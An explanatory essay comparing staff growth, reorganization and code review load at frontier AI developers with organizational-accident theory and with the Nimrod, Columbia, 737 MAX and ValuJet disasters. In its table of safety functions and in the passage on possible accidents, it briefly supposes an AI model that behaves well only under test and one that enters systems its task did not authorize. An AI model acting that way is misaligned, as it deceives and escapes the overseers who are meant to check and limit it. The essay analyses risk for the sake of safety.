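# Restructuring and growth pressure at frontier AI developers, compared with the record of organizational accidents

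## What is an organizational accident, and what is an AI developer's equivalent?

An organizational accident is one caused largely by how managers structured, funded and ran an organization, and not only by the last person's error. Researchers developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, after the gas leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the explosion at Chernobyl and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge. In each disaster, much of the trouble began before the people at the controls made their mistakes. Investigators now often examine years of budgets, schedules and reorganizations. The companies that build the most capable AI models are growing fast, merging divisions, moving or dissolving safety teams and, in some cases, preparing to sell shares. Critics have asked whether the same causes of accidents are present at these companies.

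### Latent conditions

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, supplied most of the vocabulary for organizational accidents. His *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) distinguishes them from individual accidents, such as a roofer's fall from a ladder, in which only the person who slips is hurt. An organizational accident happens in a system with many layers of protection and has causes at several levels of a company. Such accidents are rare in any one industry, but they can harm many people who had no part in the work.

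A nuclear plant has layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, physical barriers, procedures, drills and trained operators, to keep any single failure from causing harm. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and shifting. Harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes are active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the hazard. Others are latent conditions, which are weaknesses created by earlier decisions that may have been sensible. Designers, procedure writers and senior managers routinely create latent conditions, such as a thinly staffed shift or an alarm that nobody trusts. These can lie dormant for years, causing harm only when they coincide with other failures.

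The Herald of Free Enterprise left harbor in March 1987 with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The immediate cause was an oversight by the crew. But *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) notes that the crew was overworked and undermanned, and that managers were pressing hard to meet the docking schedule at Dover.

The same paper cites a 1985 analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, of 387 root causes behind 180 significant events at nuclear plants. Reason estimates that people were behind at least 92 percent of the causes, but that operators initiated only about 8 percent. Most of the others came from maintenance or managers' decisions. The 8 percent seems to count only failures to follow procedures. Lack of knowledge or training, a slightly larger category, was attributed to the organization,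 and attributing it to operators instead would make the split less striking.

Even managers who care about safety make such decisions, which Reason explained by the feedback they receive. Spending on output brings a fairly certain return that managers see quickly and clearly, whereas the benefit of spending on safety is that an accident doesn't happen, and in any given year it probably wouldn't have happened anyway. Production pressure, the push to deliver sooner or more cheaply, therefore has a constant advantage when the same people also have to judge safety. Before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, its London managers had noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in their Singapore office's dealings, but the group treasurer later said there was "always something else more pressing."

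Reason compared latent conditions to pathogens in the body, but he conceded that the comparison would fail if people could identify the pathogens only in retrospect. Any large company has understaffed shifts and alarms that workers distrust, so an investigator will always find some after an accident. The comparison needed a measure that could be taken beforehand, like a blood-pressure reading for organizations. Safety specialists now call such a measure a leading indicator.

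### Drift toward a boundary that nobody can see

Jens Rasmussen, who worked on industrial safety at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, was more interested in where the holes come from. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) begins by observing that instructions never fully determine how people work. Civil servants, for example, can disrupt an office by deliberately following every rule. Workers choose among many ways to get a job done, inside a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the company goes broke, beyond another the workload becomes more than people will bear, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe.

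Inside that space, managers push for efficiency, which moves daily practice away from the economic edge, and workers look for easier ways to work, which moves it away from the workload edge. Everyone also tries small variations, which Rasmussen likened to the random motion of gas molecules. Together, these pressures and variations cause practice to drift toward the safety edge, where there is little opposing pressure.

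That edge is also the hardest to see, partly because protection is layered. If one of a plant's four layers lapses, nothing happens, so nobody learns of it. How close one worker is to the edge depends on which protections people in other departments have let lapse. In Rasmussen's diagram of the Zeebrugge accident, separate parts of the business had added equipment to the ship, accepted overweight trucks and too many passengers, and pressed for speed, each considering its own costs. None of them could see the combined effect of these decisions. By then an ordinary variation in somebody's behavior was enough to set off the accident, and if that person had been more careful, something else would very likely have set it off later.

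Shared pressure makes it more likely that all the layers in the Swiss cheese model fail at once. Consider a hypothetical plant with four layers of defense, each of which is down one day in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all four layers are down together about one day in 10,000. But the failures might instead cluster on rush days. If one day in ten is a rush day, when each layer is down half the time, and each layer is down on about one in eighteen ordinary days, then each still fails one day in ten overall, but all four fail together about one day in 160.

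Rasmussen supported the idea of drift with court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and Flixborough, a British chemical plant that exploded in 1974. Such reports leave out companies that faced the same pressure without a disaster, so they show how drift can end but not how often it ends that way. Rasmussen also doubted the usual remedies, because people adapt to a wider safety margin and use it up, and a safety campaign works only while somebody keeps pushing it. He had more hope for making the limits of safe operation visible and letting people practice working near them.

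### The Challenger launch

Drift requires people to accept each small step. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how they come to do so, using the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped past them. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had warned of this danger in the hours before the launch.

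Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, used interviews and more than 200,000 documents to reconstruct NASA's decisions about the space shuttle boosters back to 1977. She found that managers' supposed rule violations had conformed to NASA's own rules. This contradicted the accepted story that managers knew the danger and broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Over those years, managers and engineers had together come to regard booster damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm because nothing bad has followed from it yet.

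The shuttle was a new, reusable design, so everybody expected some damage after a flight, though most flights showed none in the boosters. Each time damage did appear, engineers treated it as a raised risk, found a local cause, fixed it, ran tests and calculations, and declared the risk acceptable. Hond writes that one such fix was a heat-resistant putty. The next flights showed no damage. When a new incident occurred, the group compared it with what it had already accepted.

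NASA had told Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by flying often, and concern about cost and schedule kept the booster group from asking for the long halt that more tests would have required. People higher up were badly placed to notice the problem because the shuttle had 60 million parts, and reviewers depended on the group's analysis and could challenge only what the group showed them. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it can happen without anyone hiding anything.

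On the night before the Challenger launch, 34 people at three sites held a telephone conference about the forecast cold. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching. They had set themselves a deadline because expensive preparations would begin at midnight, and in the rush they sent out charts with errors, which NASA managers attacked unusually harshly. Thiokol's people left the call to confer, and its managers reversed the recommendation. People at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people elsewhere expected a cancellation. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers plotted temperature against booster damage for all the earlier launches and found a clear connection. The conference participants had the same data that night, but none of them had thought to plot it that way.

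This account doesn't require anyone to have been reckless or dishonest. Vaughan therefore doubted that punishment would prevent a repeat, because the next person in the same post would face the same pressures and precedents. But she traced responsibility to the agency leaders and politicians who had promised routine, cheap spaceflight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the official inquiry, was more critical of NASA's management. *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, reports his finding that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 while engineers put it at 1 in 100. The program lost two shuttles in its 135 missions.

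Vaughan found similar patterns in other research, but her theory rests mainly on this one very detailed case. The pattern can also be hard to recognize before an accident, because engineers who examine an anomaly and rightly conclude that it is harmless go through much the same steps.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Charles Perrow, another American sociologist, was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents*, a book that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. The second is tight coupling, which means that events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. A small fault can then spread before anyone understands it, and extra safeguards add complexity, so they may create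 new kinds of accident. If Perrow is right, better management cannot prevent every accident in these technologies.

Researchers based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan answered him by studying organizations that seemed bound to have disasters but almost never did, including Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. In Reason's summary, these high-reliability organizations are preoccupied with failure. They rehearse it, look for general lessons in small mishaps, and hand control to the experts on the spot when work becomes hectic. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reported that carriers performed very well with young, inexperienced crews and with half of their officers leaving every year. This suggests that high turnover does not ruin safety by itself, although the Navy has had decades to learn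 how to train replacements.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both Perrow's normal accident theory and the research on high reliability organizations. Perrow's scheme places nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Refineries belong to one of his safer categories but have a poor record. The reliability researchers had mostly studied systems that are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control, for example, keeps aircraft far apart and divides the sky into sectors so that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Near-misses do little to settle the dispute, because a history of close calls with nuclear weapons can be read as evidence of either luck or sturdy defenses. The paper concludes that risk depends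 on the design of the particular system and the uncertainties around it. This seems the soundest of the three positions, since it allows that an organization can do better or worse without promising that the right attitudes will be enough.

### Frontier AI developers and their safety functions

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They train a model on very large numbers of specialized chips, shape its behavior with further training, and then offer it to the public and other businesses. These models increasingly work as agents that write and run code, operate other software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, often inside the developer's own systems.

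A safety function is a task that somebody must do for safety, whichever team does it. The main ones at an AI developer are these:

| Safety function | What the staff do | What a lapse could let through |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Measure whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks | A release of dangerous abilities that nobody had measured |
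| Alignment testing and research | Look for deception and unintended goals, and study how to prevent them | A model that behaves well only under test |
| Safeguards | Train models to refuse dangerous requests, and build filters for what gets past | Easy misuse by the public |
| Misuse monitoring | Search for signs of crime or abuse, and close accounts | A long-running attack that nobody notices |
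| Security | Protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from outsiders and insiders | A stolen copy, beyond recall |
| Oversight of agents | Limit which systems a model can reach, and review what it does there | A model that acts outside its permitted limits |
| Release review | Check test results against the safety framework, the company's published policy on tests and safeguards | A launch on incomplete or outdated evidence |
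| Incident response | Contain a failure, find its causes and see that repairs happen | The same failure again |

Counting safety teams is a poor way to judge a company's safety work, because a company can dissolve a team and keep every function in the table, or keep the team but give it a weekend for tests that used to take a month. It matters more whether the work gets done and whether anyone who finds a problem has stop authority, the recognized power to halt a training run, test or release.

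An accident at such a company could be the public release of a model that gives real help to an attacker, the theft of a model, or a model acting outside its permitted limits, for example by entering a computer system that its task did not authorize it to enter. Each would have an immediate cause, perhaps a misconfigured server or an engineer who clicked past a warning. It would be an organizational accident if that cause did damage largely because earlier decisions had left tests unfinished, alerts unread or a worried employee with nobody to tell. Dobbe (2022) argued along these lines in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software, not of the model alone. How far ideas from ferries and reactors apply to AI companies is open to dispute.

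We need to know whether organizational change weakens these safety functions and whether anyone outside the developer could tell. NASA's reviewers worked inside the agency and had the booster group's assessments, yet they missed a pattern that had lasted for years. Most people outside an AI developer have access only to what the company publishes, what current and former employees disclose, and failures that become public.

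## How did restructuring, deadlines and budget cuts lead to past disasters?

Investigators found organizational causes behind the loss of a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft in 2006, the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. These accidents killed 367 people. Each craft had a design flaw, and the investigators examined why large, experienced organizations had not found or fixed it.

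### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, finished refueling in midair over Afghanistan, and within 90 seconds its crew had a fire warning. The aircraft exploded about six minutes later, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and reached a very hot pipe. He told an oil industry conference, in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), that the crew could not get to that part of the fuselage and that it had no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturers had created the hazard in three steps, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

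The best chance to find the fatal fire hazard came between 2001 and 2005, when the Ministry of Defence and its contractors prepared a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence that a system is safe. The inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures at three organizations. BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified," including the fatal one, and did not tell the ministry how many it had left unresolved. The ministry's Nimrod team did not read BAE's reports carefully and rated the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ, a defense technology company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for 30 years.

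Haddon-Cave's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the inquiry's chapter on organizational causes, traces part of this carelessness to a defense review in 1998. In April 2000 the ministry merged the logistics branches of the army, navy and air force into one organization of 43,000 people. Its first chief, General Sir Sam Cowan, set a target of cutting the cost of its work by 20 percent in five years. This was in addition to a 3 percent cut in the defense budget over three years and an assumption of 3 percent savings a year. Cowan told the inquiry that the figure was his own and could have been 15 or 25 percent. He had not assessed the overall risks of the program, because he regarded the target as aspirational and expected managers to assess each measure separately.

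By mid-2002 the organization had started more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives but had achieved only 5.6 percentage points of its 20-point target. Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, kept the deadline and sped up the program, which now included cutting staff by 20 to 40 percent. Britain was fighting in Afghanistan and preparing to invade Iraq, so demand for Nimrods was rising. Pledger said he had "no idea" whether the target was achievable, but felt that an officer in his position had to "salute smartly and get on with it." None of the 12 leading risks listed in the organization's 2003 business plan concerned safety.

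The reforms also put one officer in charge of each aircraft type's costs, deliveries and airworthiness, and removed layers of supervision above him. The letter delegating authority to the Nimrod team's leader focused on the change program and covered airworthiness only in the last of its 31 paragraphs. The leader was preoccupied with other duties, and his head of engineering was preoccupied with negotiating support contracts, so the safety case fell to a relatively junior manager who lacked the insight to catch BAE's errors.

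Haddon-Cave lists ten ways the ministry weakened its airworthiness system in these years, including abolishing the post of chief engineer and letting full airworthiness audits lapse. Not all ten can have contributed to the bad safety case. It was already finished by April 2005, for example, when the ministry removed the senior officer from the chain of airworthiness authority above the Nimrod leader.

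### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, which let in hot gas on re-entry. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not get them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) begins its explanation with the end of the Cold War, which removed NASA's main political justification. NASA could not get larger budgets but kept its ambitions, including a costly space station. Over about a decade, the shuttle program lost roughly 40 percent of its purchasing power. Its workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and its staff at NASA headquarters fell from 120 to 12.

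After the Challenger disaster, NASA moved management of the shuttle to headquarters so that warnings would reach the top. In 1996 it reversed this reform and gave the job back to the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program at headquarters, called this a safety issue and resigned after losing the argument. The same year, NASA handed much of the work of preparing and operating the shuttle, including safety inspections, to a private company, United Space Alliance. An advisory committee had recommended such a contract, arguing that the shuttle was now "a mature and reliable system" and needed less oversight. NASA's independent safety panel replied that this view smacked of complacency.

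Some people at NASA noticed the damage. After two close calls on a flight in 1999, a review team found important technical areas that depended on a single person, and warned against accepting a risk only because earlier flights had survived it. In 2000 NASA stopped its staff cuts early and began hiring several hundred people. But the space station was soon $4 billion over budget, and the White House made NASA's credibility depend on finishing a reduced version of it. NASA needed the shuttle to deliver a connecting module called Node 2 by a fixed date. The board considered this requirement artificial and found that it put intense pressure on the schedule.

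In a synopsis published by Spaceflight Now, the board called management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam." The staffing figures and the warnings from the time are strong evidence that NASA had weakened its safety oversight. Whether this led to the managers' response to the foam is more a matter of judgment, since managers with a larger staff might have made the same mistake. The board's proposals included an independent engineering authority, which Warwick described as responsible for all technical requirements and waivers.

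### The 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after takeoff in October 2018, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). On both flights, a program called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the pilots could not overcome it.

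The pressure on Boeing came more from a rival than from a shrinking budget. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) traces the 737 MAX's design to competition from the Airbus A320neo. Boeing could have responded with a new aircraft, but putting larger engines on the 737 was faster and cheaper, and it would spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. Engineers first intended MCAS to act only in rare, steep climbs. They later gave it more power over the aircraft while making it rely on a single sensor, and they judged the result acceptable after each change.

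The main official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's majority staff wrote it, so it has less claim to neutrality than the Columbia board's report. It blames both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* says that Boeing employees did some of the FAA's certification work and that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts. AirInsight (2020) adds that Boeing dismissed or inadequately addressed its own employees' concerns about MCAS.

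The staff's history of the aircraft also covers Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas and the change of culture that followed. This is the weakest part of the organizational explanation, because the merger happened two decades before the crashes. Boeing's wish to match Airbus quickly without new pilot training explains the design more directly.

### Five mechanisms that recur

Divided responsibility played a part in all three cases. By January 2005, the British ministry's own aviation safety center was describing the system for keeping aircraft safe as confusing and "seemingly dysfunctional." Each NASA space center kept its own safety office, although the Challenger commission had wanted a single office with direct authority over safety across the agency. At Boeing, employees acting for the FAA checked their own employer's work.

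Reorganization can also scatter experts. Before 2005, the Nimrod leader reported in turn to a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, none of whom could realistically question his engineering decisions. Around 2005, the Royal Air Force dispersed an office that had looked for trends across Nimrod units, and people at the aircraft's main base were unsure where it had gone. At NASA, some specialties depended on one person. There is less evidence on this point from Boeing.

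Warnings often did not get beyond one team. BAE's engineers knew how many hazards they had left open, but the ministry did not. In 1998 a review team warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and too little experience, but its concerns were dismissed in the note of a meeting about its report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment." At the FAA, the engineers' objections went no further than the managers who overruled them.

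People also completed safety paperwork as a formality. The Nimrod safety case is the clearest example, and audits failed to expose the problem. In February 2004 auditors called the Nimrod team's safety management "comprehensive and robust," and a second audit in 2005 was also favorable. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe the general hazard as risk management done for its own sake. A favorable audit may therefore be weak evidence that anyone has examined the danger closely.

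The burden of proof also moved to whoever urged caution. Before the Challenger launch, NASA in effect required its contractor to prove that flying was unsafe. The engineers who worried about Columbia's wing faced a similar demand. In the other two cases, people relied on past success instead of new evidence. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS had already worked on a military tanker, although the version on the MAX differed in important ways.

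Each mechanism should leave traces that an investigator could look for before an accident:

| Mechanism | Evidence for it at another organization | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Divided responsibility | Staff name different people when asked who must approve a safety decision | Each task has one named owner with the time and authority to do it |
| Scattered experts | Specialists report to managers outside their field, or only one person can do a critical task | Specialists still check each other's work, and trained replacements are ready |
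| Warnings that stop at a team boundary | One team recorded a problem that the people approving the work never saw | Objections reach the decision-maker and get written answers |
| Paperwork as a formality | Reviewers approve documents they have not read, or hazards are still open at sign-off | Reviews regularly change a design or delay a date |
| Reversed burden of proof | Work goes ahead without the required evidence unless someone can show that it is dangerous | Missing evidence stops the work by default |

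### How much do the investigations prove?

Like the court reports that Rasmussen relied on, all three inquiries started from a disaster and worked backward. Suppose that nine in ten organizations that suffer a disaster had restructured in the previous five years. If nine in ten of the others had restructured too, these figures would be no evidence that restructuring affects risk. An inquiry into a single organization can't establish how common restructuring is among organizations that avoid disaster. Even within the British ministry, about 25 aircraft teams worked under the same senior officer and the same savings target, but Haddon-Cave's task was to explain the loss of one Nimrod.

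A single accident like the loss of Columbia reveals little about the effect of budget cuts. In 1989, before most of the cuts, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put the shuttle's reliability at 97 to 99 percent per flight. The shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to service in 1988, after the Challenger disaster, and Columbia's last flight. At those rates, the chance of losing at least one shuttle was between 58 and 93 percent, so a second disaster was more likely than not even if the cuts did no harm. The board that investigated the Columbia accident thought it unlikely to be a random event, and it may still be right that the cuts raised the risk.

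The similarity between the cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave counted 12 "uncanny, and worrying" parallels between the Nimrod and Columbia, and he saw similarities to other accidents, such as the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. But NASA had helped his inquiry, and he drew heavily on earlier investigations and on Reason's work. Investigators who read one another's work tend to look for, and find, the same causes.

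Most complaints about thin staffing are not followed by an accident, but hindsight also makes the 1998 report on the Nimrod seem prophetic. Haddon-Cave accepted that almost nothing would have alerted the Nimrod leader's superiors, since his team was performing well and had passed its audits. Partly for this reason, Haddon-Cave blamed the lack of supervision on the system rather than on those officers.

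Cuts do not always come with weaker safety. Haddon-Cave considered the 1990s a high point for British military airworthiness, although the armed forces went through large cuts in that decade after the Cold War. If he is right, an organization can keep its safety system strong through years of cuts. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a campaigner's critique, disputes his dates and argues that savings at the expense of safety began in the late 1980s. In that case, the 1998 review and the 20 percent target explain less than Haddon-Cave thought. At NASA, a 1994 review found that the first round of shuttle cuts, which had lowered operating costs by 21 percent in three years, came mainly from greater efficiency.

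The inquiries are most convincing about particular decisions. Boeing made MCAS depend on one sensor, and a faulty sensor set it off. The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case misjudged the hazard that most probably destroyed the aircraft. Some doubt remains about that crash because most of the wreckage disappeared, and The Independent's *MoD cost-cutting blamed for Nimrod deaths* quotes BAE as saying that the cause "will never finally be determined." The evidence is weaker for the organizational causes behind such decisions. Haddon-Cave was sure that the ten changes to the airworthiness system did harm together but found it difficult to identify the effect of any one. Cowan denied that his savings target had cut anyone's budget or staff. Haddon-Cave reasonably rejected this, since staff had spent years looking for ways to meet the target. We can still only guess how much better the safety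 case would have been without it.

Reorganization is also a common remedy. RUSI's *Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform* notes that while Haddon-Cave was blaming constant change, another official review was urging extensive reorganization of the ministry's equipment branch. NASA moved control of the shuttle back to headquarters in 2002, as O'Connor would have wanted, and lost Columbia the next year. Haddon-Cave mainly criticized Cowan for starting a huge program without first asking how it might affect safety; he did not object to change as such. Britain had required its civil nuclear sites to ask that question since April 2000, after incidents at Dounreay, under a procedure now generally called management of change. The armed forces adopted a similar rule in 2006.

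## How fast are AI developers growing, and what does growth do to safety work?

Managers spent years cutting staff and costs before the Nimrod and Columbia accidents, whereas AI developers have more money and more employees every year. Growth spares them some of the pressures that weakened safety at NASA and the British Ministry of Defence, but it also means that many of their employees are new. At Anthropic, the amount of work that should be checked is growing even faster than the staff.

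### Headcount

Published counts of Anthropic's staff in 2026 differ by more than 2,000 people. The Information, a technology news site, put the company at around 3,000 employees in an organization chart last updated on May 18, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public in November, is a better source. It lists about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, and roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

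The figures conflict largely because they are from different dates. If Anthropic had grown steadily between the filing's two figures, it would have had about 3,700 people in mid-May, so either the count of 3,000 was somewhat out of date or hiring sped up over the summer.

The record for OpenAI is less complete. The Information reported that its staff grew from 375 to 770 during 2023. Tetley (2026) relayed a March 2026 Financial Times report, which cited two unnamed people, that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) lists product development, engineering, research and sales as the areas where the new hires were to work. Some of the researchers and engineers may do safety work, but that list does not show how many.

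| Developer | Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Anthropic | December 2023 | About 300 | The Information |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | Securities filing, via EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | September 30, 2026 | About 5,300 | Securities filing, via EconoTimes |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
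| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Financial Times, via Tetley |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 | About 8,000 (planned) | Financial Times, via Tetley |

Anthropic's headcount has grown about 2.7-fold a year since the end of 2024, slightly slower than in the two years before. OpenAI has roughly doubled its headcount every year since 2023 and plans to grow at about the same rate in 2026. Growth at Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI is harder to measure because each belongs to a larger company whose headcount includes people who don't work on AI models, such as advertising staff or, at xAI's owner SpaceX, rocket engineers.

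### How many employees are new?

Suppose a company starts the year with N employees, grows by a fraction g, and loses a fraction a of the people it started with. At the end of the year it has (1 + g)N employees, and (1 − a)N of them were there at the start. The other (g + a)N are new, so people with under a year's service make up (g + a)/(1 + g) of the staff.

Anthropic's headcount has grown about 2.7-fold a year on average since 2024 (g is about 1.7). At that rate, 63 percent of the staff would have less than a year's service if nobody left, and 67 percent would if one in ten left. The conflicting headcounts give similar results: The Information's figures imply tenfold growth in 29 months, or about 2.6-fold a year, which would make at least 61 percent of the staff new. At a company that doubles in a year, as OpenAI roughly has, at least 50 percent would be new. At a more ordinary company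 that grows by 10 percent and loses 10 percent of its people, the share is about 18 percent.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). This is not a company figure, and it adds little to the calculation above, because nearly the same median follows from the growth rate alone. If a company grows steadily and nobody leaves, the median tenure equals the time its headcount takes to double, which at Anthropic is about eight and a half months.

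A high proportion of newcomers affects safety mainly because experienced employees know things that nobody has written down. An experienced tester may know that one alarm is usually false, or that colleagues added a tedious check after something went wrong two years ago. A recent hire knows neither unless an experienced colleague explains it. The slow-growing company above has about one newcomer for every four or five experienced employees. At Anthropic's growth rate, there are at least 1.7 newcomers per experienced employee, and the experienced employees also have to interview job candidates.

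Newcomers also have trouble noticing drift in safety practices. Someone who joins after a team has shortened its tests from a month to a week will tend to see a week as normal. But people who have not grown used to a practice sometimes see what is wrong with it, as two of the Challenger investigators did.

Informal escalation, in which a worried employee goes directly to the right person, is harder in a large company as well as among new staff. If each employee knows 150 colleagues, any two people have an even chance of knowing each other in a company of 300, but a less than 3 percent chance in a company of 5,300. A large company can make up for this with a hotline, a named safety officer for each project or a rule that objections get written answers, but it has to build these channels before it needs them, and new staff have to trust them.

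Growth causes a similar problem for supervision. Fast-growing companies promote people quickly, so a new employee's manager may also be new to the post. Such a manager may not know which results justify stopping a release, or that a predecessor once stopped one.

Some organizations cope with about the same share of newcomers as OpenAI. By the same formula, half of the officers on the aircraft carriers that Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied were new each year. But a carrier's crew stays the same size, the replacements have trained for the job elsewhere in the Navy, and the job changes slowly. An AI developer can hire people who did similar work at a rival, so counting them as new overstates their inexperience. They still have to learn the company's own systems, which may have changed again by the time they do.

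*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of the early staff came from the community of people worried about AI risk, but later hires could not all come from there. Kedrosky adds that early employees may hold stock on much better terms than recent hires, so colleagues may have different financial interests. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of building AI that puts "safety and humans at the center." Five mostly anonymous accounts can't show how widespread the trouble was, and none of this establishes that a particular test or review got worse.

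### ValuJet

In one aviation case, growth itself looks like the hazard. ValuJet, a discount airline based in Atlanta, began flying in October 1993 with two used jets and had about 50 jets by May 1996. On May 11, its Flight 592 caught fire shortly after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard.

*In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain, ValuJet Airlines Flight 592* (1997) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash. ValuJet had bought more used aircraft, and SabreTech, a maintenance contractor in Miami, was refitting them. SabreTech's mechanics removed old oxygen generators, canisters that produce oxygen for passengers' masks by a chemical reaction and become very hot. The written instructions required a safety cap on each unspent generator. The shop had no caps, but mechanics signed the paperwork anyway. Other workers boxed the generators,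 which the shipping ticket described as empty. ValuJet's staff loaded the boxes into a hold with no smoke detector or way to put out a fire.

The board named three causes. SabreTech had failed to prepare, pack and identify the generators properly. ValuJet had failed to oversee its maintenance contractors. The FAA had failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in holds of that type. The board also found that the FAA inspector responsible for SabreTech's Miami shop could not oversee ValuJet's work there effectively, partly because he had so many other companies to watch.

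In February 1996 the FAA's Atlanta office warned ValuJet that it did not appear to have a structure that could handle its rapid expansion. Another part of the agency suggested considering whether to make the airline requalify for its operating certificate. ValuJet was still flying three months later. Regulators now inspect fast-growing airlines more closely.

Growth is not among the board's three causes, however, and ValuJet relied on contractors as part of its plan to keep fares low. A discount airline of constant size might have supervised SabreTech just as poorly. Fast growth also doesn't usually end in a fatal crash. JetBlue began flying in 2000, had more than 60 aircraft within five years and has never had one, though it started with new planes and much more money. The investigation supports a narrower conclusion, which is that ValuJet expanded by contracting out work without expanding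 its capacity to check that work, and a mechanic signed for an inspection that nobody had made.

### More code than people can read

AI developers are also handing much of their work to their own models. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code the company added in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which reports figures from the securities filing. In the third quarter, code per engineer per day was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review the model's work instead of writing code line by line. If the number of engineers has grown as fast as the whole staff since the end of 2024, the company now produces about 250 times as much code as it did then.

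Engineers can't review that much code the way they used to. If an engineer spent four hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same pace would take 180 hours. Doing nothing else for a 40-hour week would cover only 22 percent of it. Most of the code must now get a quicker look, an automated check or no review at all.

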